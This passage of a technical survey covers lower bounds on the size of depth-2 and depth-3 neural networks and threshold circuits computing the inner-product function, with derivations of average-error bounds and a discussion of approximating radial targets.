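No depth-2 threshold circuit with a constant number of gates can do this, even with unlimited weights. The proof by Maass and colleagues first fixes some of the inputs so that each gate behaves almost like a straight line in the plane of the two counts. There the function is a checkerboard of four quadrants. Each side of a line through the centre contains half of each colour, and a line far from the centre does not cut the relevant area. With a constant number of lines, there is some scale around the centre at which every line is either too close or too far to be useful. On inputs drawn at that scale, every gate correlates too weakly with the function to satisfy the discriminator lemma.

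### Early lower bounds for networks

Martens, Chattopadhyay, Pitassi and Zemel (2013) were early to transfer the exponential bound for IP to restricted Boltzmann machines. These machines model the probability of a string of visible bits using a layer of hidden bits that influence them. Summing over a hidden bit's two values contributes a factor of 1 + e^z to the probability of a string, where z is a weighted sum of the visible bits. The logarithm of the probability is therefore a sum of terms ln(1 + e^z), plus a linear part. This is a depth-2 network whose output weights all equal 1 and whose activation, softplus, is a smooth version of ReLU that differs from it by at most ln 2.

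According to *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, Martens and colleagues proved that machines with polynomial weights need size 2^(Ω(n)) to compute IP. However, machines of size O(n²) can represent any distribution in which a string's probability depends only on its number of 1s. Safran and colleagues point out that the lower bound was a fairly direct use of the circuit bound, for exact computation on Boolean inputs. They also mention that Mukherjee and Basu (2017) used reductions to known threshold circuit bounds to derive sublinear size lower bounds for deep ReLU networks on Boolean inputs.

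*Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (Vardi, Reichman and colleagues, 2021) uses communication complexity to prove lower bounds for IP and set disjointness that hold at any depth. The bounds are linear in d, up to at most a logarithmic factor, and extend to other piecewise linear activations.

A variant of Nisan's protocol makes this approach work for ReLU networks. The two players go through the neurons in order and determine whether each one is active, meaning that its weighted sum is positive. Once they know this for all earlier neurons, every earlier output is either 0 or a weighted sum of the input bits. The next neuron's sum is then also a weighted sum of the input bits, and testing its sign takes O(log d) bits of communication, whatever the weights. The protocol uses O(m log d) bits for a network with m neurons, while IP requires on the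 order of d bits, so m must be at least of order d/log d. This argument needs neither a weight limit nor a margin. It does not work for sigmoid neurons, because a sigmoid does not consist of finitely many linear pieces.

### What happens without a margin

The number of steps in a staircase is proportional to 1/γ, so the replacement is useless when the margin γ is exponentially small. For IP, the replacement is not needed if the first-layer weights are small integers. The sign-rank argument for THR∘MAJ then applies directly to the neurons, because its rank count holds for any activation function. If these weights are at most W in absolute value, the width must be at least (2^(d/2) − 1)/(2Wd + 1). For d = 100 and W = 10 this is 5.6 × 10¹¹ neurons, even with unlimited output weights and no margin.

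Networks of this kind compute the same functions as THR∘MAJ circuits, up to a factor in size that is polynomial in n and the weight bound W. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves this for depth-2 sigmoid circuits with integer weights up to W, real biases between −1 and 1, and no margin. A sigmoid circuit can be converted to a THR∘MAJ circuit because each neuron's weighted sum takes only 2nW + 1 values, so a staircase with one step for each value reproduces the neuron exactly.

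In the other direction, a sigmoid circuit with only the output weights +1 and −1 can replace a THR∘MAJ circuit, even one with exponentially large output weights. It encodes the large weights in the differences between its biases. If u is a neuron's weighted sum, raising its bias by a tiny amount δα changes its output by about δα·σ′(u), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. Two neurons with nearly equal biases and output weights +1 and −1 therefore act like one unit with activation σ′ and output weight δα. Changing α from 1 to 2⁵⁰ only widens the gap between the two biases, and δ can be made small enough to keep that gap tiny. Weighted sums of σ′(u + β) for enough different values of β can match any function on a finite set of values u, including the step that a MAJ gate computes. The drawback is that the margin shrinks in proportion to δ.

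The paper uses the same trick to imitate a THR∘THR circuit with s gates.

1. It writes each threshold gate as a sum of polynomially many exact threshold gates, each of which tests whether some integer L(x) is 0.

2. If λ is large, the slope σ′(λL) is 1/4 when L = 0 and almost 0 otherwise. For small δ, the difference σ(λL + 4δα) − σ(λL) is therefore close to δα when L = 0 and negligible when it is not.

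3. The sum of all these differences is close to δ times the sum in the original output gate, so it can be made to have the same sign.

The resulting sigmoid circuit has s·poly(n) gates and output weights of +1 and −1. Requiring small output weights therefore doesn't really restrict a network unless it must also have a margin. A superpolynomial lower bound for these circuits would imply one for THR∘THR, which is an open problem.

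### Bounding the weights of a sigmoid circuit

Any threshold gate can be rewritten with weights of at most 2^(O(n log n)), so we can shrink the weights of a threshold circuit one gate at a time. This does not work for a sigmoid neuron, because any change in its weights changes the real number it outputs. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* therefore treats a whole depth-2 circuit at once. If the circuit has s gates and no margin requirement, another circuit with the same connections computes the same function with weights of at most 2^(O(sn log(sn))).

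The proof replaces every first-layer weight and bias w by the positive number e^(−w). On a fixed input string, each neuron's output is 1/(1 + P), where P is a product of some of these numbers. After clearing denominators, the condition that the circuit is correct on that string becomes a polynomial inequality. There are 2^n inequalities, one for each string, in about sn unknowns. A theorem of Basu, Pollack and Roy guarantees a rational solution whose number of digits depends on the number of unknowns and the degree of the polynomials, but not on the number of inequalities. The solution may have as many as 2^(O(sn log(sn))) digits, and taking logarithms gives weights of that magnitude.

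Such weights are far too large for a staircase of reasonable size. Still, Ryan Williams's algorithmic method relies on some bound on the weights, and no bound in terms of n was previously known for sigmoid circuits. The substitution does not seem to work at depth 3, where it would lead to doubly exponential growth.

The paper also proves an almost linear lower bound for depth-2 sigmoid circuits with unlimited weights and no margin. The bound is for the selection function, which takes a table y of n bits and an address x of log₂ n bits and outputs the table entry at that address. Fixing the table only changes the biases of the gates, because the bits of y add a constant to each weighted sum. A circuit with s gates that computes selection must therefore be able to produce all 2^n functions of the address by adjusting its s biases. This family of functions has VC dimension n, which means that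 it can label n points in every possible way. The paper shows that s adjustable biases allow a VC dimension of at most 2s·log₂(12s), so selection needs Ω(n/log n) gates, and a table with 1,024 entries needs at least 55.

### Precise bounds that do not transfer

An exponential lower bound stays exponential if replacing neurons by threshold gates increases the size only polynomially, but more precise bounds may not carry over. For parity, however, a precise bound is the same for sigmoid and threshold units, provided that the weights are polynomial. In this classic case, Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath show in *Computing with Almost Optimal Size Neural Networks* that circuits of depth k + 1 need about k·n^(1/k) units for n bits, up to a factor of n^ε for any ε > 0.

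Constant-depth sigmoid networks can compute parity with fewer wires than constant-depth threshold circuits. Threshold circuits of any constant depth need n^(1+c) wires, where c > 0 depends on the depth. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* gives a depth-3 sigmoid network with O(n) wires and polynomial weights. Its first layer is a single neuron that takes all the bits as input and outputs σ((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n), a real number that encodes how many bits are 1. The second layer has n neurons, each with that number as its only input. The k-th neuron compares it with σ((k − ½)/n) and outputs nearly 1 if at least k bits are 1, and nearly 0 otherwise. The output gate takes the alternating sum of these values, as in the usual circuit for parity.

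For n = 100 the circuit has 300 wires. The first neuron's output lies between 0.5 and about 0.73, and its outputs for neighbouring counts differ by at least 1/600. Second-layer weights of about 8,300 magnify these differences, bringing every second-layer output within 1/1,000 of 0 or 1. The errors add up to at most 1/10, and the circuit has a constant margin. The same construction computes every symmetric function. A threshold gate could not replace the first neuron, because its output is a single bit and cannot encode the count.

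This advantage disappears at depth 2, where sigmoid circuits with polynomial weights and a noticeable margin need Ω(n²/log² n) wires to compute parity, and O(n²) are enough. To prove the lower bound, one approximates each neuron with many inputs by a low-degree rational function (a quotient of two polynomials) and writes the others exactly as polynomials. A circuit with E wires then has the same sign as a rational function of degree O(√E·log n), but a rational function that matches parity in sign must have degree at least n/2.

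For IP, even the number of gates differs, if the depth can grow. Threshold circuits need linearly many at any depth, and ReLU networks nearly linearly many, but the paper constructs a sigmoid network with O(√(d log d)) gates. It rests on the fact that curvature allows neurons to multiply. For small a and b,

σ(t + a + b) − σ(t + a) − σ(t + b) + σ(t) ≈ σ″(t)·ab,

so four neurons can approximate the product of two real numbers as closely as we like. Threshold and ReLU units have no such curved region.

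The network uses one multiplication to process each block of positions. It encodes the block's bits of x in one number and its bits of y, in reverse order, in another, leaving enough space between bits for carries, much as Hajnal and colleagues did when they reduced IP to multiplication. For example, with a block of two positions and base 4, if both strings are 11, both numbers are 5, and their product is 25 = 1·16 + 2·4 + 1. The middle digit, 2, is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. Adding the products from all the blocks also adds their middle digits, so the middle digit of the sum is the total number of common 1s. The network then extracts the sum's binary digits, starting with the most significant and using one neuron per digit, until it reaches the last bit of the middle digit, which is IP.

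With k blocks, the multiplications take 4k neurons and reading the digits takes about (d/k)·log d. Choosing k of order √(d log d) balances the two counts. For d = 100, a network with 13 blocks has 108 neurons, compared with 201 gates in the depth-3 threshold circuit. But the network has depth 57, because each digit depends on the digits before it, and it needs exponentially large weights. A variant that reads digits in parallel needs only o(d) neurons at any depth that grows with d, however slowly. These constructions do not contradict the exponential bound at depth 2.

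### Rebuilding the Kane–Williams bound for sigmoid circuits

Kane and Williams's lower bound of about n^1.5 gates also covers depth-3 threshold circuits with a majority vote at the output. The staircase replacement gives a much weaker bound for sigmoid circuits. It may turn a depth-3 sigmoid circuit with s gates into one with (Ws)³ threshold gates, which implies only that s is at least about √n/W. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* therefore adapts the proof to sigmoid neurons directly.

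In the original proof, fixing most of the inputs at random turns most first-layer gates into constants. A sigmoid neuron never becomes exactly constant, so at best we can show that it stays within δ of a constant. To do that, we would have to follow about 1/δ steps of its staircase, each of which has a chance of order 1/√n or more of remaining undecided. The accuracy we can reach this way is no better than about n^(−1/2), and the polynomial weights in later layers can magnify such an error until it changes the answer.

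The solution is to replace the neuron by a polynomial. After the random restriction, a neuron's weighted sum is usually either so large in absolute value that the output is almost 0 or 1, or confined to a short interval around some value μ. On such an interval, the first few terms of the Taylor series at μ approximate the output accurately. If the sum stays within 1/100 of μ, a constant approximation can be off by about 1/400, while a polynomial of degree 3 is accurate to within 10⁻⁸. Intervals of length 1/polylog(n) and a degree of order log n/log log n give an error below n^(−c), for any fixed c, which is small enough for the later layers.

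The proof still requires counting the possible circuits, and thousands of different polynomials could make that number far too large. But a second-layer neuron uses only a weighted sum of its inputs, and a weighted sum of polynomials is a polynomial of the same degree, so all the replaced neurons below it merge into one polynomial. This polynomial depends only on the roughly log n·log log n bits that the restriction left free, so it has just n^(o(1)) coefficients.

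The rest follows the original argument, with a generalised form of Andreev's function as the hard function. If the circuit had too few first-layer neurons, so few different subcircuits could feed its output gate that some table would define a function almost uncorrelated with all of them. This contradicts the discriminator lemma for neurons, which implies that at least one subcircuit has a noticeable correlation with the function. Depth-3 sigmoid circuits with polynomial weights and a noticeable margin therefore need n^1.5/polylog(n) gates and n^2.5/polylog(n) wires for a function in P. The first-layer weights can be unlimited, but the upper-layer weights must be limited, both to control the errors and to apply the discriminator lemma.

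The paper uses a similar method to prove an average-case bound for parity at every constant depth k. The proof removes one layer at a time, and after each restriction it adds the leftover polynomials to the biases of the next layer. It tracks the average sensitivity, the average number of input bits that change the output when flipped individually. This is at most s^(1−1/k)·n^(1−1/(2k)+o(1)) for a circuit with s gates, while for parity it is n. At depth 2 the bound is √s·n^(3/4+o(1)), which reaches n only when s is at least n^(1/2−o(1)). At depth k, a sigmoid circuit with polynomial weights, a noticeable margin and at most n^(1/(2(k−1))−c) gates, for a constant c > 0, has correlation at most an inverse power of n with parity. Known bounds for threshold circuits have the same form, so sigmoid neurons have no significant advantage on this problem.

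## From small average error to a correct answer on every input

The width bounds given so far apply only to networks that separate the two answers on every input. They do not cover a network that has a small average squared error but is badly wrong on a small fraction of inputs.

There are two ways to prove a size lower bound for networks that are accurate only on average. The first is to convert such a network into a larger one that is correct on every input, then apply the worst-case bound. The second is to apply the correlation argument directly to the squared error, which works because that argument uses only averages. For IP, the second method is shorter and gives a stronger result, but the first works no matter how the worst-case bound was proved.

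### Replacing one input by random ones

Safran and colleagues take the first approach, using a random self-reduction. To find the answer for a fixed input, they run the network on randomised inputs that have the same answer. If the network is wrong on only a few inputs, it will usually be right on a randomised one.

For IP, the starting point is an identity. Let x and y be fixed d-bit strings, let x′ and y′ be uniformly random ones, and do all additions modulo 2. Then

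IP(x, y) = IP(x + x′, y + y′) + IP(x′, y′) + IP(x + x′, y′) + IP(x′, y + y′).

This holds because multiplying out the products in each position gives xy once, xy′ and x′y twice each, and x′y′ four times, so only xy is left modulo 2.

For example, let x = 11 and y = 10, so that IP(x, y) = 1, and suppose the random strings are x′ = 01 and y′ = 11. Then x + x′ = 10 and y + y′ = 01. The four terms are IP(10, 01) = 0, IP(01, 11) = 1, IP(10, 11) = 1 and IP(01, 01) = 1. They add up to 3, which is odd, in agreement with IP(x, y) = 1.

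Each of the four pairs on the right is uniformly random on its own, whatever x and y are. With an ordinary program for IP that is right on most inputs, we could run it on all four pairs and add the answers modulo 2. A depth-2 network has no room for that last step, because adding modulo 2 would take another hidden layer. Safran and colleagues instead lay the four pairs end to end and treat them as a single input to a network for a longer IP:

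X = (x + x′, x′, x + x′, x′) and Y = (y + y′, y′, y′, y + y′).

In the example, X = 10 01 10 01 and Y = 01 11 11 01. In three positions, both strings have a 1, so the longer IP is again 1.

### Making the long input look random

This trick makes X and Y far from uniform, because together they have 8d bits but contain only 2d random ones. The network's average error under the uniform distribution therefore gives little information about its error on them. Much of the proof deals with this problem.

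Each position j of the original strings contributes four pairs of bits to the long input, one pair per block.

| Original pair (xⱼ, yⱼ) | Pairs in the four blocks |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | four copies of one random pair |
| (0, 1) | (x′ⱼ, 0) twice and (x′ⱼ, 1) twice |
| (1, 0) | (0, y′ⱼ) twice and (1, y′ⱼ) twice |
| (1, 1) | each of the four possible pairs once |

Safran and colleagues make two more changes that do not change the answer. They append D = 100d more random positions to both strings, redrawing them until an even number of them have a 1 in both strings. Then they apply the same random permutation of positions to both strings. The appended positions add an even number of common 1s, and the permutation does not change their number.

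After the permutation, only the counts of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 can distinguish the input from a uniform one. Given these counts, every arrangement is equally likely, as it is for a uniform input. The counts must therefore resemble those of a uniform input.

When d = 100, the long input has 10,400 positions, and in a uniform input each pair occurs 2,600 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 44. The input is furthest from uniform when x and y are all zeros, because every random pair then comes in four copies. In that case, a pair's count has a standard deviation of about 17 in the four blocks, around a mean of 100, and about 43 in the padding. The standard deviation of the total is about 47, close to the 44 of a uniform input. If x and y are all ones, the blocks contain exactly 100 of each pair, and the standard deviation of the total is about 43.

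This requires the random strings x′ and y′. If we only padded and permuted an all-zero x and y, the input would have d pairs 00 instead of the d/4 expected by chance. That surplus grows like d, while the random fluctuations grow like √d, so for large d the padding could not hide it.

### From near-uniform inputs to a bound on the error

The proof needs more than the two distributions being close in the usual sense of assigning similar probabilities to every event. A network with a small average squared error may still have enormous errors on a few inputs, and even a slightly higher chance of drawing those inputs could make the average error large.

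Safran and colleagues therefore measure closeness by the L2 norm of a distribution, the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. Let r be the norm of the randomised input's distribution divided by that of the uniform distribution. Equivalently, two independent draws coincide r² times as often as two uniform ones. If the network N has average squared error ε on uniform inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

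E|N(X, Y) − IP(x, y)| ≤ r·√ε

for every fixed x and y, where the average is over the random choices. With D = 100d they prove that r is at most 8. Their network for the long IP has error at most 1/398 (a little of the original 1/400 is lost in moving from a continuous domain to bits), so the right-hand side is 8/√398, or about 0.40.

This step turns a statement about most inputs into one about every input. For every x and y, a randomised copy of the network is off by about 0.40 on average, though a single copy may still be badly wrong.

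### Absorbing the changes and averaging the copies

Once we fix the random choices, each bit that the long network receives is xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ, yᵢ, 1 − yᵢ or a constant. All of these are linear in the original bits, so no extra layer is needed to produce them. Suppose x′₁ = 1, and a neuron has weights 3 and −5 on the two places that hold x₁ + x′₁. Its weighted sum then contains

3(1 − x₁) − 5(1 − x₁) = −2 + 2x₁,

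which is a weight of 2 on x₁ and a change of −2 in the bias. Constants also go into the bias, and the permutation only decides which weight belongs to which bit. Each original bit enters the long input twice, so a weight limit of C becomes at most 2C, while the biases grow to at most the order of dC.

Each set of random choices thus gives an ordinary depth-2 network with the same width as before, on the original 2d bits. Safran and colleagues average n independent copies, and the result is still a depth-2 network because it is a weighted sum of neurons.

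Let B be a bound on the absolute value of a copy's output. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean. With n = 2500·B²·d copies, it implies that the average on one fixed input is more than 0.04 from its mean with probability at most 2e^(−2d). There are 2^(2d) inputs, so the probability that this happens on at least one of them is at most 2·(4/e²)^d, which is below 1 for d ≥ 2 and about 4 × 10⁻²⁷ for d = 100. Some set of random choices must therefore work for all inputs. Fixing those choices gives a deterministic network whose output is within 0.41 + 0.04 = 0.45 of IP on every input.

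Replacing the neurons with staircases of threshold gates adds another 0.04 to the error, so the sum is still above 1/2 where IP is 1 and below 1/2 where IP is 0. A threshold at the output makes it a circuit for IP. Safran and colleagues finish with the bound of Hajnal and colleagues, in the form given in *On the Representational Efficiency of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* by Martens, Chattopadhyay and colleagues. In this form, a weighted sum of threshold gates that stays within 1/2 − δ of IP on all inputs, with weights up to C, needs on the order of δ·2^(d/3)/C gates.

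The number of copies is polynomial in d, C and the original width m, so the lower bound is still exponential, but the polynomials are large. For a sigmoid network with m = 1,000 and weights up to 10, B is about 10⁴, and for d = 100 the proof makes 2.5 × 10¹³ copies. In general n grows like m², so the averaged network has width of order m³, and applying the staircase lemma squares that width. The final inequality is roughly m⁶ ≥ 2^(d/3). Since the original network worked on strings of length k = 104d, m must be at least about 2^(k/1900), up to polynomial factors.

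Most of this loss is avoidable. An average of n copies has n times as many neurons, but each has an output weight n times smaller, so the total output weight is the same as for one copy. The version of the discriminator lemma for real-valued neurons depends only on the total output weight, not on the number of copies. Using this version would raise the exponent to about k/208. The remaining loss comes from the padding.

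### Why the proof stops at 1/16

Safran and colleagues remark that 1/400 is arbitrary and that their method can reach any constant below 1/16. The reason is visible in the estimate for r in their appendix:

r ≤ 2·(1 + 4d/D)^(3/4) / (1 − 48d/D)².

Rounding the averaged network at 1/2 gives the right answer if r·√ε is less than 1/2, so the method tolerates errors up to 1/(4r²).

| Padding D | Bound on r | Errors the method tolerates |
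|---|---|---|
| 100d | 7.6 | below 1/232 |
| 1,000d | 2.21 | below 1/19.6 |
| 10,000d | 2.02 | below 1/16.3 |
| limit | 2 | below 1/16 |

More padding lowers r towards 2 but also makes the long IP longer, and so reduces the constant in the exponent.

Safran and colleagues see 1/16 as close to 1/4, the error from always outputting 1/2, and take this as a sign that their analysis is very tight. But the analysis leaves open whether a small network could reach an error of, say, 1/10. The gap between 1/16 and 1/4 seems to come from two steps that are looser than necessary.

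The padding is conditioned on having an even number of common 1s. At least half of all paddings do, so the conditioning at most doubles the probability of each. The appendix doubles every probability but still sums over all paddings, including those with an odd number. Summing over only the even ones lowers the limit for r from 2 to √2 and raises the tolerated error to 1/8. The limit cannot go below √2, because the randomised input always has the same answer as (x, y) and so reaches only about half of all strings.

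The other is rounding at 1/2. Let μ₁ be the long network's average output over the inputs where IP is 1, and μ₀ its average over the inputs where IP is 0. With enough padding, the randomised input is nearly uniform among the strings with the right answer, and the averaged network outputs something close to μ₁ or μ₀. It is enough that these two numbers differ, since the threshold can go halfway between them. If the average squared errors on the two groups are ε₁ and ε₀, then μ₁ is at least 1 − √ε₁ and μ₀ is at most √ε₀. The two errors average to ε (IP is balanced up to an exponentially small amount), so

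μ₁ − μ₀ ≥ 1 − √ε₁ − √ε₀ ≥ 1 − 2√ε.

This is positive for every ε below 1/4, so with these two changes the self-reduction would cover the whole range in which a bound is possible.

### Using the correlation bound directly

The same difference of averages makes the self-reduction unnecessary for IP. A network whose average outputs differ between the two groups is correlated with IP, and a small network cannot be correlated with IP.

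Let f be IP with values 0 and 1, and let g = f − 1/2. Suppose that a depth-2 network N has average squared error ε over uniform bit strings. We can split the expectation of N·g into two parts:

E[N·g] = E[f·g] + E[(N − f)·g].

The product f·g equals 1/2 where IP is 1 and 0 elsewhere. IP is 1 on a fraction 1/2 − 2^(−(d+1)) of inputs, so E[f·g] = 1/4 − 2^(−(d+2)). Since g is always 1/2 or −1/2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the other part by √ε/2 in absolute value. Therefore

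E[N·g] ≥ 1/4 − √ε/2 − 2^(−(d+2)).

The inequality is tight apart from the exponentially small term. A function that outputs 0.7 where IP is 1 and 0.3 where IP is 0 has error 0.09, so the right-hand side is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1, which equals the expectation on the left.

Now write N as a sum of m neurons with output weights of at most C. Some neuron h must satisfy

|E[h·g]| ≥ (1/4 − √ε/2)/(m·C),

again up to an exponentially small correction. (A constant added at the output contributes at most C·2^(−(d+1)), because g is nearly balanced.)

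A neuron whose activation has total variation V over the relevant interval is a constant plus a weighted combination of threshold gates, with total weight V. The bound on the correlation of a single gate with IP then gives

|E[h·g]| ≤ V·√2·d·2^(−d/2)/4,

up to lower-order terms. Combining the two inequalities,

m ≥ (1 − 2√ε)·2^(d/2)/(√2·d·C·V).

This is the earlier bound for networks with a margin, except that 1 − 2√ε replaces the margin. If the activation has Lipschitz constant L and all weights and biases are at most C, then V is at most 2L(2d + 1)C. In that case, the width is exponential for every fixed ε below 1/4 as long as C is polynomial.

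ReLU neurons satisfy a slightly better inequality. If a neuron's weighted sum is a(x) − b(y), its output max{a(x) − b(y), 0} is the length of the set of numbers s with b(y) ≤ s ≤ a(x). For each s, the pairs (x, y) satisfying this condition form a rectangle, which has correlation at most 2^(−d/2) with IP by Lindsey's lemma. Integrating over s shows that the neuron's correlation with IP is at most R·2^(−d/2), where R is its largest possible output. This argument doesn't require cutting up a staircase, so the factor d disappears, and the width must be at least (1 − 2√ε)·2^(d/2)/(2CR).

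For d = 100 and weights up to 10, the two bounds give the following widths.

| Average squared error | 1 − 2√ε | ReLU neurons needed | Sigmoid neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/400 | 0.9 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹¹ |
| 1/16 | 0.5 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 3 × 10⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.249 | 0.002 | 6 × 10⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁹ |

Even the figure in the last row far exceeds the roughly 200 neurons that suffice for zero error with two hidden layers. More generally, if ε = 1/4 − η, then 1 − 2√ε is at least 2η, so a network with polynomial width and weights can improve on the constant 1/2 only by an exponentially small amount.

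### Published versions of the direct argument

The pieces of this argument were already known. Martens and colleagues extended the technique of Hajnal and colleagues to networks of real-valued neurons with monotone activations. They proved that a softplus network needs at least δ·2^(d/2)/(2(2dC + ln 2)) neurons to represent IP if its output weights equal 1, its other weights are at most C, and its outputs are at least δ away from zero on the correct side. Their bound is worst-case, but the exponent is the same.

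Work on which functions networks can learn includes average-case versions. In *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2022) consider a function equivalent to IP on uniformly random bits. They show that depth-2 networks with polynomial size and weights and a 1-Lipschitz activation cannot even weakly approximate it, that is, beat a trivial predictor by an inverse polynomial amount. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) state the corresponding separation from depth 3, where a ReLU network of polynomial size computes the function exactly.

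Both results use other measures of error. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues use the hinge loss, max{1 − F·N, 0}, where F is the function with values +1 and −1. A network that always outputs 0 has loss 1. The loss is never less than 1 − F·N, so a network with average loss 1 − δ has E[F·N] ≥ δ, and the bound on the correlation of its neurons applies. The theorem in *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* covers convex losses whose slope is at most 1. It doesn't cover squared error, whose slope grows with the size of the error, but the Cauchy–Schwarz step above handles that case.

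Some depth separations are less extreme. According to Malach and colleagues, depth-2 networks seem able to weakly approximate the target functions in the separations of Eldan and Shamir and of Daniely, so shallow networks may approximate these functions noticeably better than a constant does, though not well.

Hardness this strong also affects learning. Malach and colleagues prove that no efficient statistical-query algorithm can even weakly learn the family of functions that compute IP on an unknown subset of the positions, including when the algorithm may output a depth-3 network. Such an algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. Two functions whose subsets differ in t positions have correlation 2^(−t), so these averages barely distinguish them. The result needs a family of functions because an algorithm could output a single known function, such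 as IP, without looking at any data.

### Why neither argument covers circuits that err

Both arguments require the network's output to be a plain weighted sum. They don't show that depth-2 threshold circuits fail on average, and the small circuit that tests whether at least d/4 positions have a common 1 does noticeably better than chance.

The weighted sum inside that circuit is the number of common 1s, and its correlation with IP is only of order d·2^(−d). All of the circuit's advantage comes from the threshold at the output, which a network would need a second hidden layer to produce. The squared error depends on the value of the sum, not just on which side of the threshold it falls, as a circuit's error rate does.

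The self-reduction has the same problem. Averaging many copies of a circuit requires summing their thresholded outputs, which adds a layer.

### What each argument needs

The self-reduction needs a function whose inputs can be randomised, by operations linear in the input bits, without changing the answer. It also needs a worst-case lower bound that exceeds the polynomial increase in size. For IP, any proof of such a bound would do. The network's outputs must be bounded as well, because the number of copies grows with B². With exponentially large output weights, the average would need exponentially many copies, so the self-reduction does not transfer the sign-rank bound, which allows such weights.

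The correlation argument needs no symmetry in the function. It needs a bound on the correlation of every single neuron, under the same distribution that measures the error. For IP that bound uses only the fact that the rows of the ±1 matrix are orthogonal. The argument therefore works equally well for any other 2^d by 2^d matrix of +1s and −1s with orthogonal rows, including ones with no structure that a self-reduction could exploit. (If such a matrix is less balanced than that of IP, the imbalance enters the estimate, but orthogonality keeps it below 2^(−d/2).)

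By the converse of the discriminator lemma, a worst-case bound against circuits with small output weights implies a correlation bound for all threshold gates under some distribution. This bound covers constant gates, so the function is nearly balanced under that distribution. The squared-error argument then shows that small networks with limited weights do hardly better than 1/2 there. The self-reduction adds control over the distribution, which the converse does not describe.

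For IP, the correlation argument already works with the uniform distribution, so it could replace the self-reduction in the theorem of Safran and colleagues. Their step from bits to the unit ball applies to any Boolean function that is hard to approximate on average over the cube, and it lowers the error bound by an arbitrarily small amount. Using the correlation bound would therefore raise the constant in their lower bound from 1/400 to any number below 1/4.

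## Which smooth targets and input distributions can be hard

On uniformly random bits, small depth-2 networks approximate IP hardly better than a constant. With real inputs, we can choose any smooth target and any input distribution, but many choices cannot give a bound that is exponential because of the dimension d alone. Some bounds require the target to get steeper or the accuracy to get finer as d grows. For other choices, a depth-2 network of polynomial width provably approximates the target.

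### Trading steepness, accuracy and radius

Suppose a target f has Lipschitz constant L, and no small depth-2 network approximates it with average squared error below ε on inputs in a ball of radius r. In a 2019 paper subtitled *What is Actually Being Separated?*, Safran, Eldan and Shamir point out two ways to turn f into an equally hard target with Lipschitz constant 1.

- Divide f by L. If a network approximates f/L, then L times its output approximates f, so the error bound becomes ε/L².
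- Replace f(x) by f(x/L) and stretch the input distribution by a factor of L. The error bound is still ε, but the radius becomes rL.

Neither change affects the width or the ratio √ε/(L·r), though some weights change by a factor of L. The Lipschitz constant, accuracy and radius in a bound can therefore all be constant only if this ratio stays above some positive constant as d grows.

IP fails this test if we only shrink the cube. For d = 100, its inputs are the corners of a 200-dimensional cube with side 1, and each corner is √200/2 ≈ 7.1 from the centre. Distinct corners are at least 1 apart and IP changes by at most 1 between them, so its Lipschitz constant on the corners is 1. The correlation bound implies that small networks with moderate weights cannot reach a squared error of 0.2.

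| Version of IP, d = 100 | Radius | Lipschitz constant | Hard squared error | Error of the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cube | 7.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Cube shrunk to the unit ball | 1 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Shrunk cube, outputs divided by 7.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

The ratio is 0.063 in every row, and in general it falls like 1/√d. In the last row, the hard error is 2/d times the original one. A lower bound of this kind leaves open how the width depends on d and on the error. If the width has to be 2^d at an error of 1/d, it might grow exponentially with d at any fixed error, or it might be polynomial in d and exponential only in the inverse of the error. The second is true for some natural families of targets.

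### Radial targets

Radial functions, which depend only on the distance ‖x‖ from the origin, look like ideal hard targets because each neuron varies in only one direction, while a radial function varies in all of them. Similarly, approximating a sphere by a polytope takes exponentially many faces. Radial functions are easy for networks with two hidden layers, because the first layer computes x₁² + … + x_d² and the second applies a function of one variable to the sum.

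Safran, Eldan and Shamir proved that depth-2 networks of width exp(O(δ⁻⁹·log(d/δ))) can approximate every 1-Lipschitz radial function on the d-dimensional unit ball to within δ at every point. For fixed δ, this width is polynomial in d. The proof works for ReLU, sigmoid and other standard activations.

1. It starts with neurons that compute e^⟨w,x⟩, where w is a random unit vector. Their average over all w cannot depend on the direction of x, so it is a radial function, F(‖x‖) = 1 + ‖x‖²/(2d) + ‖x‖⁴/(8d(d + 2)) + …. An average of only 36/δ² neurons is within δ of F on the whole ball, in any dimension. For δ = 0.1 that is 3,600 neurons.

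2. Each exponential is a function of one variable, so a few ReLU or sigmoid neurons can replace it.

3. Combining copies of F at different scales isolates single powers of ‖x‖. For example, F(2c‖x‖) − 4F(c‖x‖) + 3 has no constant term and no ‖x‖² term. It starts with 3c⁴‖x‖⁴/(2d(d + 2)), and the later terms are negligible when c is small. Dividing by the coefficient leaves ‖x‖⁴. The division also magnifies any error in F, so higher powers need wider networks, but the width for each fixed power is polynomial in d and 1/δ.

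4. Any 1-Lipschitz function of ‖x‖ on [0, 1] is within δ of a polynomial in ‖x‖² whose degree is of order 1/δ³. This degree does not depend on d.

The resulting networks are impractical. With δ = 0.1, the exponent of d is of order 10⁹, and d raised to that power exceeds 2^d until d reaches tens of billions. Still, the theorem shows that no exponential lower bound can hold as d grows, whatever the input distribution on the unit ball, because the approximation is good at every point.

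*Depth separation beyond radial functions* (Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to another family. On a region of constant radius, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate, to constant accuracy, any constant-depth network whose weight vectors have constant norm and whose activations are O(1)-Lipschitz. If a small depth-3 network computes a hard target, its weights must therefore grow with the dimension.

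### Uniformly distributed inputs

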